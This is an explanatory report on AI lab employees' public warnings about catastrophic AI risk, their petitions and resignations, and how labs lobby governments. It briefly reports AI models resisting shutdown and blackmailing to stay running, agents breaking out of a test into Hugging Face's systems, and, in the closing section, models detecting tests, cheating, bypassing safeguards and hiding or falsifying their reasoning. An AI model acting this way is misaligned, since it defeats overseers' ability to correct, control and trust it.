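# Public warnings of catastrophic risk by AI company employees, and their effect on company lobbying

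## How does an AI company speak to government, and who decides what it says?

Frontier AI companies, or "labs", such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their employees have publicly warned that the technology could kill very large numbers of people, perhaps everyone. The companies also lobby governments over how to regulate it, through paid lobbyists, meetings, testimony, letters on bills and replies to consultations. The people who give the warnings and the people who lobby mostly work in different departments, and they do not always want the same laws.

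### What staff mean by catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In the simplest scenario, a person uses a model to develop a weapon or mount a cyberattack. In another, a model with access to computer systems acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot easily stop it. Anthropic raised both possibilities when it registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company told investors that models could "resist shutdown" and blackmail people to stay in operation.

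Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, worries chiefly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, so that progress feeds on itself. People might then have no time to check one generation of models before the next arrives, and a flaw in one could pass unnoticed into its successors. In September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, though he thought the risk from present models low, as TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reported. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon expected systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources, according to the fuller text in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*

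Anthropic's filing on its own is weak evidence of what anyone there believes. US rules require a company that sells shares to disclose anything that might hurt the investment, and its lawyers have good reason to be thorough. Even so, Anthropic's list of risks is unusually long. It runs to 93 pages, compared with 38 for the rocket and AI company SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Staff have described much the same dangers in posts that securities law did not require.

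Legislators often use a much lower threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that SB 3261, a 2026 Illinois bill, defined a "catastrophic risk" as an incident in which a frontier model could cause the death or serious injury of 50 or more people. A company can therefore endorse a law on catastrophic risk without taking a view on extinction, and a researcher who fears extinction may consider the same law irrelevant to that concern.

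### The groups inside a lab

Researchers and engineers build the models. Coxon, for instance, worked on pretraining, the first large stage of making a model, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety teams study how models might go wrong and how to prevent it. Some people do both, and safety-minded researchers have often clashed with colleagues on the commercial side. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until autumn 2024, frequently had to settle arguments between the two groups, according to Fortune (2024). By August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within months.

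A company's global affairs team sets its positions and delivers them to governments. Public policy staff typically advise their employer on regulation and liaise with officials, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says*. They tend to come from politics. Chris Lehane, who runs the team at OpenAI, worked in the Clinton White House, helped Airbnb fight local housing rules, and then helped set up a political fund for the cryptocurrency industry. Three people OpenAI hired for state policy in September 2026 had Republican, Democratic or industry backgrounds. One was Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026).

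The difference in background has caused some unease. *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* draws on Lapowsky's interviews with 18 people, including former OpenAI employees. One recalled that colleagues were shocked by a magazine profile of Lehane's methods in the cryptocurrency fight and wondered why the company employed him. Other interviewees admire him, and a friend said Lehane has to believe in a cause before he fights for it.

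Executives oversee all of these groups, and a board, at least formally, oversees the executives. OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days. Lapowsky treats the episode as a turning point for the company's politics. Lehane, who had advised Altman through it as a consultant, joined OpenAI early in 2024 and was leading its policy work by August. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023) explained that Anthropic's founders tried to create a counterweight by ceding control of the board to outside experts with only a limited financial interest in the company's success. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed by current and former lab employees, argued that special governance structures would not be enough to overcome the companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight.

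Investors supply many of those incentives. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggested that if a rival released a stronger chatbot first, analysts might judge a publicly traded Anthropic too slow and too safe. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic lists disagreement over its political and social stances among the risks to its business.

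### Who approves a position on a bill

No lab appears to have published how it decides its position on a bill. Reporting on OpenAI suggests that senior executives and the global affairs team decide, without most researchers. In May 2023, Altman proposed to the US Senate that developers of large language models be licensed, but he has since retreated from the idea. OpenAI (2026) published its public policy agenda under the heading "Global Affairs".

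The clearest example of how these decisions are made is from 2024, when OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Lapowsky reports that the decision surprised some longtime staff, who thought the bill fairly mild, so they probably had no part in it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief of strategy, then told staff they could sign an open letter supporting the bill, which let them disagree publicly but didn't change the company's position. OpenAI says it had opposed the bill before Lehane took over policy, so his arrival cannot fully explain the decision.

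Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that two years later, employees unhappy with some of OpenAI's policy actions complained to the global affairs team and, in May 2026, to Lehane in person. They evidently thought he and the team made the decisions. All of this evidence concerns one company and relies on a few unnamed employees. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta may work differently.

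### The channels, and what each one discloses

OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* lists direct lobbying, membership of outside organisations, political committees and partnerships with governments among the ways the company engages in politics. Outsiders can learn much more about some of these channels than others.

Federal law requires companies and firms that lobby to register and report every quarter, and anyone can search their filings in the official database of *Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) Reports*. OpenAI has its own lobbyists and also hires outside firms. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, counted four outside firms in the first quarter of 2026. The best paid was Miller Strategies, whose registration names OpenAI as its client. A quarterly report lists the amount spent, the lobbyists' names and the specific bills or government actions they worked on, but not whom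 they met. Under the filing instructions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Page Two*, a filer writes "Senate" or "Department of Agriculture" without naming the individual office.

These reports also don't show which side a company took. A company that lists a bill may support it, oppose it or want one clause changed, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. The spending totals also vary by source. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, put third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different accounting definitions, with Nvidia using one from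 the tax code and the two labs using the one in the lobbying statute.

An employee generally counts as a lobbyist only after making at least two lobbying contacts and spending a fifth of their time for the employer on lobbying, so executives who visit Washington occasionally may not count. According to guidance from the law firm Skadden, companies disclose the issues a lobbyist works on, but not those that only other employees handle. In July 2026, days after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, Altman held closed-door meetings in Congress and the White House, according to *Big AI is Blitzing Washington*, a Common Dreams opinion piece hostile to the companies. The public could learn that the meetings took place, but only the people who attended know what Altman asked for.

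A witness at a legislative hearing speaks under their own name and on the record. PPC Land reported that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified in 2026 in favor of SB 3444, an Illinois bill on AI companies' liability, so the public did not have to infer the company's position from a lobbying form. Testimony does not reveal what the company's lobbyists say to legislators before and after the hearing, including the wording they ask for.

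A letter on a bill commits the company to a view in writing, but the public sees it only if the sender or recipient releases it or someone leaks it. In October 2026, OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in support of mandatory "effective shutdown controls" and yearly independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Staff can also write letters opposing their employer's position, as OpenAI's did over SB 1047.

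Governments often invite written comments while they draft a policy, and agencies commonly publish the replies. A company's reply tends to be the fullest statement of what it wants, in its own words. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI proposed to the US government that AI companies get relief from regulation in return for working with it, according to Exame. Companies know that journalists and rivals will read these documents, so they are more likely to make awkward requests through another channel.

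A company can also pay a trade association to lobby for it. The law firm Skadden advises that the company must count the lobbying share of its dues in its own reported spending. Under U.S. House of Representatives registration rules, the association must name a member only if that member contributes more than $5,000 to its lobbying in a quarter and takes an active part in planning or directing the work. A lab can therefore help pay for a campaign against a bill without being named in the association's filing. Even if it is named, outsiders cannot see what it told the association to say or whether it objected.

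**Super PACs and non-profits.** A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate with them. It must name its donors. 501(c)(4) non-profits can also campaign on political issues, and they do not have to name theirs. The two often work as a pair. Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI executives and investors, has a sister non-profit, Build American AI. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, a marketing agency working for the non-profit offered social media influencers sums such as $5,000 a video to present Chinese AI as a threat. The public learned of the offer because the agency happened to approach a journalist.

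In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI regulation. OpenAI does not give to groups like that or to super PACs. Lehane said this is because the company wants to keep control of its political spending, Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*.

### Personal capacity

An employee who speaks or donates in a personal capacity does so as an individual, not on the employer's behalf. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, used the phrase when he wrote in September 2026 that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. This allowed him to be blunt without committing Anthropic to anything.

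The same label applies to political donations. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that employees may donate as they like, that they speak for themselves when they do, and that no outside political group represents the company. It applies this rule to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, who with his wife, Anna, has given $25 million to Leading the Future. The distinction is legally sound, since the money is the Brockmans' own.

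The separation between a president's personal donations and the company's position is harder to maintain in practice. Legislators know that a company's president helps to run it, so they may reasonably guess that the president's opponents are also the company's. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in May 2026 that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project, and later that the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Leamer may have used the company's name as shorthand for its president, but the phrase "personal capacity" should prevent that confusion. OpenAI also acknowledges that Lehane, its head of global affairs, was consulted when Leading the Future was starting up, though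 it says he has no part in it now.

Researchers' personal views reach government with far less backing than company lobbying. Researchers can post, resign or sign letters. In July 2026, 1,224 lab employees signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development, known as pacing. Zvi reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By October, Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, was describing elite researchers at the labs as leaders of a revolt against their own companies. These researchers have no formal say over what the global affairs team asks for, but the labs cannot build their models without them. When staff disagree with their employer's lobbying, do their views change it?

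## What have employees said in public about catastrophic risk?

Since 2023, lab employees have made increasingly specific requests in their warnings about AI. In May of that year the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did many of their researchers and well-known academics. The organisers deliberately left out remedies so that people who disagreed about regulation could sign together, and signing did not commit anyone to any action.

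Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, was one of the signers. He had left Google earlier that month so he could talk freely about the risks, and he has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Most lab employees who shared his worries had more to lose by speaking than Hinton, who was 75 and famous.

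### The 2024 letter on the right to warn

Several safety researchers left OpenAI in the first half of 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led its team on controlling future systems, wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from voicing his concerns, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published the "Right to Warn" letter. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, one worked at Google DeepMind, and one used to work there. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

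The signers listed dangers ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction, but most of the letter is about disclosure. They argued that the companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have little obligation to tell anyone. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Confidentiality agreements stop many employees from doing so, and ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, while much of what worried the signers was legal.

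They asked the companies for four commitments: not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to punish employees who go public after other channels have failed. They did not ask any company to build AI more slowly, and they made no requests of governments.

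The next prominent resignation was harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reported that he meant a series of interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. He asked nothing specific of the labs or governments.

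### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It is by far the largest public statement by lab staff.

The signers write that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this isn't guaranteed. They report that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It is hard to predict how much this recursive self-improvement (a term the signers don't use) would speed up progress, but they see "a real risk" that AI's capabilities will outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems.

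The signers therefore argue that companies, governments and society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. No company or country is likely to slow down alone, because each faces intense competitive pressure to keep going while others do. Slowing everyone together would require tools that do not yet exist. The signers' only request is that the US government support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

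They do not say what the tools would be. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that outside experts described neutral, government-backed checks as one possibility. These could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. Some of them compared these checks to nuclear arms control.

Staff asked the US government to help with tools that would make it possible to slow AI development, but several news reports treated this as a request for a slowdown. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), for example, reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party to support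 it.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the evening of the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The count reached 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. News reports in September still put it at just over 1,300, so almost everyone who signed seems to have done so in the first week.

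The list includes people with a large say in what the labs build. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, both signed. Anthropic's signers included its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several co-founders, including Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. At Google DeepMind, Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who runs safety and alignment work, were among those who signed. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, signed too. Leike, by then at Anthropic, signed two years after he left OpenAI in protest. SpaceX, the large American developer that owns xAI, had no prominent signers, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called it conspicuously missing.

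Many executives signed the petition, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so it is a poor example of staff confronting their employers. It asked the US government to solve a problem that management and staff said they shared. The 2024 letter, by contrast, had 13 signatures and set employees against management.

### More signatures or plainer words

Unlike the 2023 statement, the petition does not mention extinction. It also does not use the words "pause", "stop" or "slowdown". Zvi thinks the drafters made these choices to attract signatures. In his view, a letter that says more gets fewer signatures, especially from important people, and the drafters handled that trade-off about as well as they could.

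He singles out the drafters' decision to separate preparing for a slowdown from starting one, which let people sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down. "Pacing" was also a new term, without the history of "pause" or "shutdown". The drafters did not describe the worst dangers, so nobody had to endorse a particular view of them.

Comments from signers suggest that the wording brought together people who disagreed and who probably would not all have signed a blunter text. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping" and called this the first letter of its kind that seemed reasonable. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently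 want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it with current methods, thought the price too high. He went through the petition clause by clause, in comments that Zvi reproduces, and accused its signers of "softpedaling". His main objections were these:

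- The opening line, that a better future "is not guaranteed", is a strange way to describe experts who disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. Engineers who talked this way about a bridge would look very bad, and the authorities would close the bridge at once.
- "To realize AI's potential" assumes that AI is a good thing in need of some extra care, when its potential includes wiping people out.
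- "Emerging risks" has two meanings. A legislator will think of models that escape from tests and hack companies. Soares suspects that many signers had in mind future systems that replicate, build their own industry and crush humanity.
- Security measures and oversight sound reassuring but would be nearly useless once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

Soares wished the signers had said that the world may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. But he welcomed what they wrote about automated research and their clear request for help, and guessed that communications teams had fought over every phrase.

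Zvi agrees with Soares that the first sentence is weak, and he prefers Soares's version of the clause about buying time. But he believes the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures, and he defends the ambiguity about risk as deliberate and correct. He argues that security and oversight would help somewhat, and that advocates can show later that these measures are insufficient. The signers also say they are building on existing work to monitor new models. Soares read this phrase as a way to avoid blame, but Zvi thinks they were pitching the idea to the White House as an extension of its own policy.

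Nobody tested a stronger draft, so any estimate of how many signatures it would have lost is a guess. There is better evidence for Soares's suspicion that signers meant more than they wrote. Marks, the Anthropic safety researcher, wrote six weeks later that many lab staff "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the intent of the petition. Ball and viemccoy evidently intended something milder. A legislator who read only the petition could not have known how many signers agreed with Marks.

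### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, had far less standing than the petition's best-known signers. On September 8, 2026, he announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry after three years of pretraining research, the last four months of it at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X about OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and of "gambling with our lives".

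He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press, but he said he had heard the same people express fear in private. He wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand them but think no one else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (Financial Express, 2026) quotes him calling this "a hubristic gamble" that a private company had no business taking.

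Coxon's charge of irresponsibility concerns the decision to race at all. He offered no evidence of a broken rule or a hidden incident, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he did not accuse either lab of faking its safety work. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a competitor. He expected it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in oversight.

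His other reasons came from daily work with the models. He said they now routinely detect when researchers are testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. The Hugging Face break-in added to his fears. He told a New York Times reporter, in an article carried by The Irish Times, that the decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until "eventually it kind of snapped".

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, which makes it harder to dismiss his warnings as advertising. Critics of the labs often dismiss such warnings this way, reasoning that a product powerful enough to end the world must be worth a lot of money. Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, so he does have a financial interest in the industry.

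According to Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejected Coxon's comments as untrue at a Goldman Sachs conference. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, instead attacked Coxon's expertise, comparing asking him about extinction to "asking your AC guy about climate change". Delangue's objection is reasonable when applied to forecasts, since training large models does not make anyone an authority on whether humanity will survive them. It is weaker against Coxon's account of what his colleagues say to each other, which he was well placed to hear. When the BBC asked Coxon about a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet, he said it could become realistic within six months to a year, a prediction others will be able to check.

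### The colleagues who replied

More senior people at Anthropic quickly backed him. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, wrote "Jacob is correct here" in the post where he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Delangue's objection doesn't apply to Hubinger, whose job is to work on that problem.

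Marks wrote that extinction, or something similarly bad, could happen "in the next few years", but he gave no probability of his own. He also wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried, though he offered no figures for this. He said that developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise get ahead.

He also described the technical problem in more detail than Coxon had. Developers cannot program an AI to behave as they want, the way they can with ordinary software. They can nudge it towards better behaviour, but they have no method that reliably aligns it. He wrote that the plan, as far as there is one, is to make each generation of AI good enough at alignment research to align the next one better than people can align today's. This relies on the same automation of research that the petition's signers feared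 might get out of control.

A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg. Earlier resignations had not drawn such open agreement from remaining employees, and had reached much smaller audiences. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because the American public had turned against data centers in the months before. He cautions that a bigger audience does not in itself make Coxon's warning more credible than Hinton's or Sharma's.

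Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also said that week that AI companies needed to "slow down". Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote on September 11 that he was "worried that AI will kill us all", whether through near-term or long-term risks. Neither gave a probability in the remarks The Irish Times published.

Some of OpenAI's senior researchers had voiced doubts before Coxon resigned. Two days earlier, Pachocki wrote that racing ahead "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reported that Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, posted hours before Coxon that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had simply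 made the labs' internal discussion public.

### From a right to speak to a slowdown

Some frightening warnings come with modest requests. The 2023 signers raised the possibility of extinction and asked only for attention. The least demanding specific request, in the 2024 letter, was for a right to speak. A lab that agreed to it would risk embarrassment but could keep building at the same speed.

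Transparency requirements would make a company disclose information even if no employee came forward. When Jason Wolfe of OpenAI signed the 2026 petition, he asked the US to begin with stronger transparency about how labs train their most advanced models, how they use them internally and how fast they are progressing. He argued that without this information, the public and policymakers cannot make democratic decisions about the pace of AI.

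The petition asks for readiness to slow down, which would take money and diplomacy but would not delay any model. Supporters of this step differ on how many countries must take part. The petition calls for an international effort, while Ball thinks an agreement between the US and China would be enough to begin with.

None of the three joint statements includes the most demanding request, which is to slow down now. Individuals have made it, including Steele and, in personal comments, some of the petition's signers. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Coxon called for more coordination between companies and suggested that even a temporary pause on improving models' capabilities could be necessary, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He thought the July break-in had made agreements between American labs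 more achievable, but he told the BBC that a slowdown would have to include China.

Six employees told the New York Times that some workers were urging executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. Gao and Coxon had both stressed coordination, which posed a legal problem for executives as well as a commercial one. Two people with knowledge of the matter said the companies feared breaking antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to pause.

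## Do these statements represent what staff believe?

No one appears to have published a survey of how likely lab employees think a catastrophe is. The evidence consists of a petition, some polls on related subjects and what employees have told journalists. It suggests that serious concern is widespread among senior researchers, especially at Anthropic, but it doesn't show that most staff share it.

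### Counting the signatures

On July 28, 2026, the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Andrew Trask posted a count of its signatures by company, which Zvi reproduces. Trask searched the petition's web page for each company's name and divided the number of matches by the number of employees LinkedIn showed for that company. The last two columns below, which are not Trask's, show what the rates would be if only researchers counted, using assumed numbers of researchers at each company.

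| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of all staff | Assuming half of staff are researchers | Assuming a quarter are researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 19.6% | 39.2% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 8.3% | 16.7% |

Counting only researchers makes sense because the labs also employ many salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, who may have no strong view on automated AI research. But there seems to be no public figure for the number of researchers at any of the three. The calculation also overstates the rates by treating every signer as a researcher, when some do other work. Google DeepMind began as a research laboratory and may still have a larger proportion of researchers than the other two, in which case its true rate would be nearer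 the lower figure. The signers would be a majority of Anthropic's researchers only if the company had fewer than 1,092 researchers, which is less than a fifth of its staff.

Trask's own figures are approximate too. LinkedIn users report their own employers, so its totals can include contractors and former staff, and they miss anyone without a profile. A text search could also match a company's name in a signer's comment. The petition then grew from 1,134 signatures that evening to 1,324 by August 2. If the later signers were spread across the companies in the same way, the final rates would be about 11.5% at Anthropic, 3.9% at OpenAI and 2.3% at Google DeepMind.

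Anthropic's rate is about three times OpenAI's and five times Google DeepMind's. Hiring may explain part of the difference. Anthropic asks all candidates in a culture interview about putting the company's mission ahead of its future share price, according to Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026). This probably selects for people who worry about safety, so Anthropic's staff are a poor guide to opinion at other labs. Anthropic's chief executive also signed, which may have encouraged his employees to do so.

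### Who signed and who didn't

The petition's organisers recorded only agreement, and only from employees who heard about it and came forward. A pollster would have chosen whom to ask and also recorded the people who said no.

Many of those who didn't sign may still be worried. Some will have missed the statement, and others may have thought it too weak or doubted that the US government was the right body to ask. Some were probably afraid to sign. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signers withheld their names, and others presumably didn't trust even that protection. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times, in an article carried by The Irish Times, that people had long kept quiet because they were "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist".

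Junior staff may also have heard less about the petition. Zvi thinks the organisers focused on senior people, and that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed. If so, the overall rate understates support among the people with most influence over research, and is weak evidence of what other staff believe.

The signers made the same request but did not agree on how great the danger is. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that a change of pace "may be needed" and that having the option was "obviously good". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said the world might never use that option. Other signers sounded more troubled. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now "kind of" wished they were harder. A Google DeepMind employee who signed as Xerxes wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it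 will keep doing so when it matters.

Zvi concludes from the petition that many lab employees expect automated research to speed up soon and are "terrified" of what might follow. What they signed is close to the claim about their expectations, but Zvi is guessing that they are terrified, and that description fits Penington much better than Nanda. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the petition, so some employees could have signed because it was easy to agree with.

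### What the labs have asked their own staff

The largest published poll of lab employees seems to be one that Anthropic ran from August 9 to 12, 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 1,334 Anthropic staff with those of 10,980 US adults. The staff came from every department, and the researchers did not weight their answers, according to a Korean summary by Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. The staff who took part were about 24% of the company, based on LinkedIn's total for late July, and numbered well over twice as many as the people who had signed the petition.

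The questions covered five topics: what AI will be able to do, how quickly organisations will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and how easily people who lose their jobs will find new ones. On the first topic, respondents estimated when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

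Catastrophic risk was not one of the five topics. The answers bear on it indirectly, because someone who fears losing control of superhuman AI usually expects such AI to arrive soon, and Anthropic's staff overwhelmingly expect rapid progress. But an employee can expect AI to be making great discoveries by 2030 and still believe that people will keep it under control. When the researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model, the median for staff implied that the US economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030. That would be an extraordinary boom, but the forecast doesn't show whether staff expect it to end badly.

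An earlier Anthropic study was narrower still. Shibu (2025) reported in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* that in August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people about how AI was changing their work. In its *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic asked engineers, among other things, how much of their work they expected to involve Claude, its AI model, a year later, and how much they could hand over to it completely. The engineers worried about losing their skills, collaborating less with colleagues and eventually having no job. One said it felt like "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job".

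By early 2024, AI Impacts, an outside research group, had run three polls of published AI researchers about the risk of extinction, but most of these researchers don't work at the leading labs. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described a common complaint about this work, that it distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. A survey of lab staff would have to deal with that complaint, because asking only for the odds of extinction would not show whether respondents thought it was the most important problem. Informal polls of people who specialise in AI risk have included a few lab employees and produced high estimates, but people tend to enter that field because they are already worried.

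### What employees say in private

Jacob Coxon accused senior people at the labs of sounding calmer in the press than they do in private. He told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues increasingly spoke of "crunchtime" and "endgame", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’*.

Other accounts are similar. The New York Times interviewed a dozen employees across Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in September 2026. Nine of them said that staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had met after the Hugging Face break-in to discuss what to do, and that many at those meetings agreed companies were building AI too fast. A month earlier, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted a source who described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers since the break-in.

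Some of the gap between private and public speech existed because few people outside the field had been listening. Leading AI researchers have long openly debated "p(doom)", their slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and commonly put it at 10%, 20% or far higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the panic when millions of people learned of this in the week Coxon resigned.

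On November 24, 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. She drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said the models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

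Their fears were fairly specific. Labs train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating, including by bypassing safeguards. Researchers have also relied on a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", at which point many existing safety methods would fail.

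The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about keeping the strongest models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

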